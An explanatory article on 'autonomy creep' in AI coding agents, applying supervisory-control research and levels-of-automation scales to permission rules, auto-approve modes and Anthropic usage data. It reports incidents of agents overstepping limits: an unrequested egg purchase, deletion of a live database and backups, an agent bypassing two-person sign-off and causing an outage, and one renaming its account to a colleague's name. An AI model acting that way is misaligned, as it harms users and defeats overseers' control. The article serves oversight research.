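# Measuring the gradual growth of AI agents' autonomy with supervisory control research

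## What does it mean for an AI agent to gain autonomy a little at a time?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. The people who use an agent decide how much it may do before it has to ask them, and they can extend this limit gradually, allowing one more kind of command this month and skipping one more review the next. The agent's decision authority can then grow through small steps, none of which anyone treated as a decision about its total authority. Autonomy creep is a working label for this growth, not an established measure, and it has no agreed unit or scale. As it happens, people are left overseeing a machine that mostly runs itself. That job is much older than AI agents, and engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades in cockpits and power plants under the name supervisory control.

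### From a goal to an action

Researchers and companies disagree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the result. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. This emphasizes who chooses the steps, which matters most for oversight.

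In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe how that choice comes about. A person states a goal in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan. An action layer, which is software connected to files, web services and other programs, then carries out the plan. The agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, so a single request can set off a long series of actions. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this cycle into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. It uses the word "harness" for the software that keeps the cycle running without a person.

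Passi and Singh distinguish between handing over action and handing over discretion. A user who gives an agent a goal hands over both, since the agent has room to judge how to reach that goal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, includes an example. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card.

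### Prompts, rules and modes

The usual limit on this discretion is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve one action before taking it. For example, the manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reproduces a prompt for the command `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. The user sees the command and a one-line description of it, and can choose among four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

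The "don't ask again" answer creates an allow-rule, a stored setting that permits a class of actions without further prompts. Claude Code normally saves the rule in the project's settings, where it applies to every later session in that project. Approval to edit files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. A quick answer during one task can therefore apply to later tasks that nobody had in mind at the time.

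How much a rule permits depends on small details of its wording. In Claude Code an asterisk stands for any text, so the rule `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` lets it run every command of the version-control program git, including those that throw away unsaved work. Users can also write rules that forbid an action or require their approval, and these override any allow-rule, however specific. Claude Code enforces the rules independently of the model, so telling the agent in conversation to leave something alone affects what it attempts but not what the rules permit.

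Auto-approve means any setting that lets the agent act without a person approving each action. Claude Code has several such settings. One accepts file edits and common file commands inside the working folder and leaves the user to review the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and by default blocks actions such as deployments to live systems and mass deletion of cloud storage. A third mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. In current versions, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default. Many new users therefore start with a level of delegation that users of earlier versions got only by changing a setting.

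### Supervisory control and its five roles

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with a boss and staff. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The paper's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing automatically. More complex ones include aircraft and nuclear plants. In the paper's strict sense of the term, the computer acts on new information with "only blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor", which fairly describes an agent working under an allow-rule.

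Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who chaired the workshop behind that 1984 report, divided the supervisor's work into five roles:

- Planning: deciding what to hand to the machine, within what limits, and when to shut it down.
- Teaching: turning the plan into instructions the machine can carry out.
- Monitoring: watching normal operation and making minor adjustments.
- Intervening: breaking into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or take over in an emergency.
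- Learning: drawing on experience to plan better next time.

These roles run at different speeds. The supervisor monitors and adjusts from moment to moment, goes from intervening back to giving new instructions after a longer delay, and applies lessons to the next plan only at long intervals. The list of roles varies slightly between sources. The 1984 report uses "instructing" where other texts use "teaching", and an essay by Sheridan on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website lists six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate one.

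Sheridan had in mind machines that followed instructions, whereas an AI agent works out much of the procedure for itself. To see whether his scheme still fits, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised. Planning was still a distinct stage, but it now included the first round of teaching, because a plan in plain language already serves as the instruction. Developers did much of the checking in a separate review after the agent had finished. They also described a stage that Sheridan's scheme lacks, which the researchers named "Wait", when the agent runs and the developer does something else. One developer used the time to plan and instruct another round of work, while another sometimes watched YouTube.

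The sample is small. The researchers also explained Sheridan's framework to the participants before they drew, which may have made the drawings resemble it more. If anything, that explanation makes the Wait stage more credible, because the participants could not have taken it from the framework.

### Approving, watching and setting policy

An agent's autonomy depends largely on what role a person has while it works. If someone must approve each action, the agent waits for their answer, so nothing happens while they are distracted. If someone watches and can interrupt, the agent carries on unless they act, so a moment's distraction lets an action through. Someone who only sets policy decides in advance what the agent may do and learns of particular actions afterwards, if at all.

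Moving from approving an agent's actions to watching them leaves the same person in front of the same screen, but that person now has to notice a problem, understand it and react before the action takes effect. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent took roughly nine seconds to delete a company's live database and the backups stored with it.

Researchers use different terms for these positions. Immanuel Barshi, who writes about the oversight of automation in critical systems, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who directly controls a machine, from one "on the loop", who supervises and must be ready to intervene. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, uses "eyes on" for a person who supervises a workflow, "mind on" for one who sets goals and constraints, and "mind off" for one who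 sets only policies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "approver" comes fourth, close to full autonomy, because the agent turns to that person only when the stakes are high. A developer who answers a prompt for every command is closer to the "operator". Human factors researchers have built finer scales, the best known with ten levels, but a label such as "human approval" is not very informative unless the reader knows which actions require approval.

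### Three things that can grow

"The agent has become more autonomous" can mean that it is able to do more, that it has permission to do more, or that it does more with nobody checking. These can grow separately.

Ability and permission are the easier pair to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues rate them on separate five-level scales, and in their framework an agent's ability limits how much permission it can have but doesn't determine how much it gets. They compare the agent to an employee who is fully capable of a task but still needs a signature. They also report giving a data engineering agent at their company less permission than its ability would have allowed. Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

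What the agent does unsupervised depends on people's habits as well as on settings. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. They classified each incident by the role people actually held at the time, which is a better guide than the role a policy gave them. They describe the amount of delegation as "fixed at deployment". For a team that keeps changing its rules and reading habits, this phrase has to refer to the arrangement in force on a given day, which may differ a good deal from the one at launch.

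A new model can raise an agent's ability while the rules stay the same, so that an old allow-rule now covers more ambitious work. A new rule can widen the agent's permission without a change of model. Unsupervised activity can grow even when the model and rules stay the same, because somebody stops reading the logs.

### Autonomy creep in an invented team

The nearest established category to autonomy creep is what Wang and colleagues call "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others. They found it in 44 of their 695 incidents. In one, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. That access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The category only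 partly overlaps with autonomy creep, because it includes a single grant that outlives its purpose, whereas creep is an accumulation of grants, each of which may be sensible when made. The figure of 44 also does not show how common creep is, because the incidents come from public records of harm and controversy, which would not include creep that has so far hurt nobody.

The following example is invented. A software team starts using a coding agent and changes its arrangements over six months.

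| Month | What changes | What a person still looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet: the agent asks before every command | Each command, before it runs |
| 2 | An allow-rule for test commands | Each command except tests |
| 3 | An allow-rule for any Python command | Only commands other than tests and Python |
| 4 | Auto-approve | The work as it happens, with the option to interrupt |
| 6 | Five agents run in parallel | Only the finished code changes |

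Month 3 is a bigger step than month 2, although each appears only to let one more routine command run without a click. A Python command can delete files, contact outside services or start other programs, so permission to run any Python command is in practice permission to do almost anything the team's own accounts can do. Anthropic lists a rule allowing this among those that "grant arbitrary code execution", and Claude Code suspends it whenever the user enters auto mode so that the reviewing model sees those commands. A team using Claude Code that chose auto mode in month 4 would therefore have restored a check on its Python commands, even though that step appears to reduce oversight.

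The team has not given up oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. In month 6 the team can still do all of these except live monitoring. There is also a good reason to move in this direction, since, as Passi and Singh point out, an agent whose every action needs review loses much of its practical value. A team could look at the month 6 arrangement as a whole and reasonably choose it, but this team never did so and instead reached it through a series of choices about prompts, and then about how much to read.

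The last change is also the hardest to trace. Between months 4 and 6, the agent does more work that nobody sees until it is finished. The model may stay the same, and the agent's permissions do not change, so an audit of the team's permission settings would not detect the shift.

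## How do levels-of-automation scales describe who decides?

A level of automation is a position on a scale of how much of a decision a machine makes and how much it leaves to a person. Human factors researchers have built such scales since the 1970s, and AI researchers have recently added their own. These scales can help describe how the invented team's coding agent went from asking about every command to running alongside four others while someone looked over the finished code. However, they measure different things, and most leave out at least one of the team's steps.

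### Ten levels for a single step

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how a human operator and a computer could share control of a remotely controlled undersea vehicle and its mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank thought a fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the time, so they set out the options between full human control and full autonomy. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, uses the levels to answer the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

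The coding examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the computer does | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone | The developer types every command |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | A tool lists every possible fix |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | It lists the three best fixes |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends a fix, which the developer makes |
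| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | A permission prompt |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | "Running in 30 seconds unless you cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The command runs and its result appears on screen |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The command goes into a log that nobody has to open |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it sees a reason to | The agent's summary mentions the command if the agent thinks it matters |
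| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No prompt, veto or report |

The biggest break is between level 5, where the machine waits for the person's answer before acting, and level 6, where it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upward the machine makes the whole decision, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. These upper levels fit AI agents rather well. An agent that finishes with a summary of what it considers important is reporting at level 9, even if it also keeps a full log.

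Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that most people know the scale only in this condensed form. The original table ran to three pages and listed the person's functions and the computer's functions in separate columns, with arrows showing how one function led to another. These functions included requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting on it. The table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step".

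For a coding agent, a step is roughly one command, so the invented team has a level for each kind of command rather than one level for the whole month. In month 1, every command is at level 5. In month 2, test commands move to level 7 because they run without approval and the developer sees the results. Other commands stay at 5. In month 3, all Python commands also move to level 7.

In month 4, auto-approve puts every command at level 7. The month does not count as level 6, even though the developer is watching and can interrupt, because level 6 requires the machine to give the person time to object before it acts, and auto-approve does not pause. By month 6 the commands are at level 8, because the logs exist but nobody has to open them. If a person must accept each finished change before it joins the project, that step is still at level 5.

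A single figure for each month requires a choice about how to combine these levels. The highest level in use was 5, 7, 7, 7 and 8 in months 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The level that applied to most kinds of command was 5, 5, 5, 7 and 8 in the same months. Neither figure changed between months 2 and 3, although the Python rule was a much bigger step than the rule for tests.

### Four stages instead of one line

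Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage a person goes through in dealing with a problem: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is described by four levels instead of one. A car's navigation app, for example, collects traffic reports and predicts arrival times without help. It then recommends a route, which the driver may ignore, and leaves the steering entirely to the driver.

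Three levels per stage are enough for the invented team. At the "low" level, nothing happens at that stage without a person. At "medium", the agent and a person each do some of the work, and at "high", the agent does it alone.

| Month | Highest of the ten levels | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Low | Medium | Low | High |
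| 2 | 7 | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| 3 | 7 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| 4 | 7 | High | Medium | High | High |
| 6 | 8 | High | High | High | High |

Months 2 and 3 now look different, because permission to run tests mainly gives the agent information, whereas permission to run any Python command lets it choose and make changes. Month 4 has the same single figure as those two months but is a large step at two stages.

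The change in month 6 is at the analysis stage. While the developer watched the work, both the developer and the agent read the error messages and test results, and the developer could reach a different conclusion. Once nobody is watching, only the agents interpret this evidence until the work is finished.

"Carrying it out" is high even in month 1, when the agent had to ask about everything, because the agent ran each approved command itself. A permission prompt restricts the selection of actions, but once the person approves an action, carrying it out is as automated as it would have been without the prompt.

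These scores depend on judgment. Running a test is an action, and test code can have side effects, so another rater could reasonably put month 2 at medium for selection too. The profile would then show no difference between months 2 and 3. The profile also leaves out what an action can affect. "Medium" in month 3 describes a rule that permits almost anything, but it would equally describe a rule that only lets the agent fix spelling in comments. A team keeping such a profile would also need to record which systems and files the agent can change.

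### When one system counts as more automated

Researchers who compare systems in experiments often need to know which has more automation overall. They rank systems by degree of automation, using three rules that apply when everything else is equal:

- A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation.
- The same level at a later stage counts as more automation.
- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages counts as more automation.

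The resulting ranking is ordinal, which means that it puts systems in order but does not measure how far apart they are.

Each month in the invented team's history has a greater degree of automation than the one before, because its profile is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. This ranking doesn't require anyone to decide whether analysis matters more than selection, so it is a reasonable way to record autonomy creep, provided that someone keeps the profiles.

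The ranking fails when one system is higher at an early stage and the other is higher at a late one. Suppose that in month 7 the team decides it has gone too far and considers two remedies. It could return to the month 4 arrangement, in which the agent acts without approval while a developer reads along. Or it could bring back prompts for every command that changes something, with a developer who answers them from the agent's one-line descriptions and otherwise does not follow the work. Scoring low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2 gives these profiles:

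| Remedy | Acquiring | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out | Simple total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read along | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Answer prompts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If all stages count equally, reading along leaves more automation in place than answering prompts. If analysis counts three times as much as the other stages, the order reverses, with reading along scoring 9 and answering prompts scoring 10. There is no accepted way to weight the stages. The team can therefore use the ranking to show that its agents gained authority from month to month, but not to determine which of these remedies takes back more of it.

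### Roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues built their scale around the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and each of their five roles comes with controls that the user must have:

1. An operator plans the work, and the agent acts only when the operator calls on it or approves.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can edit what the agent has done or take over at any point.
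3. A consultant gives advice and can request changes, but may have no way of taking over directly.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

The hypothetical developer starts out closest to an operator, although the agent does much of the planning that an operator would do. The same role fits months 2 and 3, when most kinds of command still need approval. In month 4 the developer becomes a collaborator, because they can interrupt, edit and take over. Collaborator is only the second of five levels, yet the same arrangement scores 7 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. These results are compatible because the five-level scale describes the user's controls, while Sheridan and Verplank's describes whether the agent waits for an answer.

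Two scores are defensible for month 6. The agent's design has not changed, so the developer is still a collaborator by design, but in practice now behaves more like an approver who sees only finished work. A scale of designed autonomy gives the first score, so it would miss a change caused entirely by people paying less attention.

The roles also leave out how much the agent can affect. Feng and colleagues do this deliberately because they treat autonomy as separate from agency, their term for the capacity to act. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The month 3 rule for Python commands increased what the agent could do without asking but barely changed the developer's role.

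To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose giving the agent a set of tasks and a standby user. The agent first works alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the user helps a little in the next round, for example by approving or rejecting actions, and a little more in each later round. The least involvement that brings the agent up to the target determines its level. This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from capability. An unreliable agent would need a lot of help to finish its tasks, so it would score low on autonomy even though it was free to act alone. They offer the procedure as a sketch and report no results from it.

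They also suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it whenever one of these changed. This requirement would give a team a reason to recheck the total each time it added a tool.

### Permission as a separate scale

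The ExxonMobil framework, by Zheng and colleagues, has five permission levels. At A1, the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it. At A2, it only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible or have another safeguard. At A4, it pursues a goal without approval for individual steps, some of which may be irreversible. At A5, it runs operations within policies that people set beforehand.

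Reviewers start at the highest level that the agent's capability allows. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider lower ones. If even A1 is too risky, the application needs a redesign. One of the company's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Reviewers of this system judged it capable of supervised action but restricted it to advice, because mistakes with equipment in a well are largely irreversible.

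On this scale, the invented team is at A3 in month 1, when a person approves every command, and stays there in month 2 as long as test runs are harmless or easy to undo. In month 3, the team no longer meets the conditions for A3 unless it has some other safeguard, because the Python rule also covers commands that nobody can undo. This framework identifies the biggest step better than the ten levels or the five roles do, because its levels depend partly on whether people can undo what the agent does.

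By month 6 the agents are working at A4, which the team never authorized. The framework would help only if someone compared the level on record with how people actually worked. It also relies heavily on a company's existing risk questionnaire to determine whether a risk is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work how much reviewers differ when they assign levels, and both of their examples come from their own company.

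### Scoring the code that runs the agent

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess agents by reading their orchestration code instead of running them. This code passes a model's output to tools and other agents and brings back the results. Reading it is cheaper than testing a live agent, and the agent can do no damage. They rated each of five attributes, two about impact and three about oversight, as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

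| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the agents' interaction |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user |
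| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven got it for having no human in the loop. None got the highest rating for observability, because all of them kept at least some record.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cihon and colleagues call this substantial. Agreement was lowest on actions, at only 0.30. The researchers attribute the low score to developers adding custom tools or other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an application can do. Actions are the attribute that matters most for a rule like the one in month 3, but a sample of ten applications is too small to show how general the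 problem is.

The method would give the invented team's agent the highest rating for actions from month 1, because it could already run code, so that rating could not rise later. A reviewer who also read the permission settings would see the human-in-the-loop rating rise from lower in month 1 to higher in month 4. The middle rating is for agents that run until a person tells them to stop, which doesn't fit months 2 and 3 well, because some commands needed approval and others didn't. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and say the answer may depend on what kind of action comes next.

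They also found that having a human in the loop can be misleading when an application contains several agents, because one agent may consult the user while other agents do the work without consulting anyone. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how user and agent interact. For example, the invented team's last step, in month 6, would leave no trace in the agent's code except perhaps a setting for the number of agents.

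### Objections to the idea of levels

All of these scales assume that it makes sense to rank arrangements between people and machines, which Johnson and colleagues doubt. A machine that only lists options may have more influence over the result than its low level suggests if it leaves out options the person has no other way to learn of. The same applies to an AI agent that proposes three plans for its user to choose from.

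Their second complaint is that a level depends on the size of the task. Their example is the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entries could follow a road but couldn't handle traffic. Such a vehicle is partly autonomous if the task is to complete the course and fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, so a level is meaningless unless the task is stated. This is a serious problem for people who quote a level for an entire AI agent, but much less of one for a team that scores each kind of command.

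"Autonomy" also has two everyday meanings, and Johnson and colleagues argue that a single scale confuses them. A machine can be self-sufficient (it needs no help) or self-directed (it is free from outside control). A machine at level 6 may do all the work without help but start only when a person tells it to, which would make it fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed.

Instead of levels, they propose designing around interdependence. For each function, the designer lists in a table what the person does, what the computer does and what each needs from the other. To approve an action, for instance, a person needs the computer's reasoning and an indication of its confidence. To select an action, the computer needs the person's preferences and constraints. For the invented team, the table would show that reviewers in month 6 have to accept finished changes without seeing the failed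 attempts and error messages they saw in month 4. This is more useful than finding a move from level 7 to level 8, because it suggests what to repair. However, the method produces no ranking, so it is less suited to showing that authority has grown over time.

Some airlines reportedly taught pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels but later dropped it, because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off in combinations that do not fit a single order.

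The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the single line for a different reason, which is that a scale from manual to automatic treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. For example, a modern camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. The invented team could keep its five parallel agents but have them work on a separate copy of the project, where a person can undo any change and nothing reaches customers without a sign-off. The agents' individual commands would still be at level 8, but the team would have far more control over the outcome. This kind of control depends on somebody noticing when a change needs to be undone.

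### What the defenders of levels reply

Sheridan replies that critics have mistaken the purpose of the scale. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticize the use of levels for automated cars, quote him saying that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". He also thought the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles did not suit their context. This is a fair defence of the 1978 table, which is restricted to a single step. It works less well for the four-stage model, which he also co-authored, because the abstract of Parasuraman and colleagues' paper offers "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", and critics can fairly hold the model to that.

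Christopher Wickens, who also helped develop the four-stage model, has defended a more limited use of levels, in which researchers rank systems to compare how people perform with them. An order is enough for this purpose, and the experiments that he and his colleagues compared did not include the case in which the ranking fails. For research, this answers the complaint about ordering, but companies that give agents more authority can still run into that case, as the choice between the two remedies in month 7 shows. The objection that levels are static is easier to answer. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes work on adaptive automation, which reassigns functions between person and machine in real time, so a level can describe a moment instead of a whole system.

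David Kaber, an engineer who has studied levels for many years, concedes more. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he opened a journal issue on the dispute by listing criticisms, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". This is true of the ten levels. Two teams could both have agents at level 7, with a named engineer answerable for the results on one team and nobody answerable on the other.

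Kaber's response is to widen the models rather than abandon them. Two of the critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, "heartily agree" with him about bringing in teamwork and trust, but are more doubtful about using levels to make predictions. They cite a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed a large supply of human performance data, calibrated to each new design. Researchers still disagree about whether a system's level of automation predicts how well people cope when the automation fails, which is a question for experiments.

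## How much authority have people handed to AI agents, and how is it measured?

A level or a role describes one arrangement between a person and an agent. To show that these arrangements are changing across thousands of users, researchers need records of what people permit and what their agents do. The companies that sell the agents hold most of these records, and much of what is public comes from Anthropic. Other sources cover OpenAI's coding agent Codex, open-source projects and agents that businesses built for themselves, but few measure the same thing.

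People can grant an agent authority that it doesn't use. Granted autonomy is what an agent's permissions would let it do without asking, while exercised autonomy is what it actually does without a person approving or watching. For example, a rule that allows every Python command grants a lot of autonomy, even in a week when the agent only runs tests. Settings files are evidence of granted autonomy, and activity logs are evidence of exercised autonomy.

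### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. The API covers a much wider range of uses, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the researchers studied its traffic as individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message.

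For Claude Code, the main unit of measurement was the turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

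It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions may have changed as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

Turn length is only a rough guide to autonomy, as the researchers acknowledge. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and a long turn may just mean that the agent is stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague for information. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and would count as substantial autonomous work if judged by duration, but of its 98 actions, only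 the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models are not the whole explanation, because a new model should produce a jump. It also concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The first inference is reasonable, although the curve would also be smooth if users took some weeks to trust each new model with longer tasks.

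The evidence for an overhang is weaker. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this is human working time, not how long the model runs. The estimate is also for tasks the model completes only half the time, and a 50% success rate is a weak argument for leaving an agent unsupervised. Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

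### Auto-approval and interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as users steadily coming to trust Claude Code more. It adds that the tool asked about every action by default at the time, so part of the rise may reflect users adjusting it to suit them.

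The rise could also come partly from who keeps using the product. The curve groups sessions by the experience of the account, and the people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all of the first group but only 30 of the second reach 750 sessions, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Some of the actual rise probably reflects changed habits, since everyone who auto-approved had to depart from the default, but the curve does not show how much.

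Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported instead that these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible because the rate nearly doubled but rose by only about four percentage points.

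Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in the largest group, at 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users had all the help they needed. Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns were twice as long as beginners', experienced users who interrupted 9% of their turns would interrupt slightly less often per hour of agent work than beginners do. The number of interruptions per hour would therefore be a better test of whether people are still watching.

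Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A new model that asked fewer questions would therefore work alone for longer even if nobody changed a setting.

### Scoring 998,481 tool calls

Claude rated a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API data for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low when the agent seems to be following explicit instructions and high when it seems to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and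 7.7 for autonomy.

These scores are more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measurements. For example, the low risk score for trading looks odd, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. It also believes many of the riskiest actions, such as building hidden ways to steal access keys, were security tests.

Most actions were low-risk. About 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

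The researchers treat their figures for human involvement as upper bounds because, when they checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it sometimes classified cases as having human involvement when there was none. It was nearly always right when it classified a case as having no human involved. The figures could also be too low, because a customer may have people review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

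The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring. It represents about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the overall percentages do not show how many of these had a person involved. The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so an agent that edits 500 files has 500 chances of appearing in it, while one that sends a single payment has one. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

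All of this comes from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations, so they relied on Claude to classify them and checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

### What users' settings permitted in June 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports on granted autonomy more directly. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for a programming language such as Python, which the post calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

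The 5% and 43% could be percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written rules. The wording suggests all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had written a rule had permitted almost anything. If the percentages cover only users with rules, about half had. Either way, the invented team's step in month 3 is common.

The post also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes any users who later tightened their settings. A more useful figure for current practice is that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

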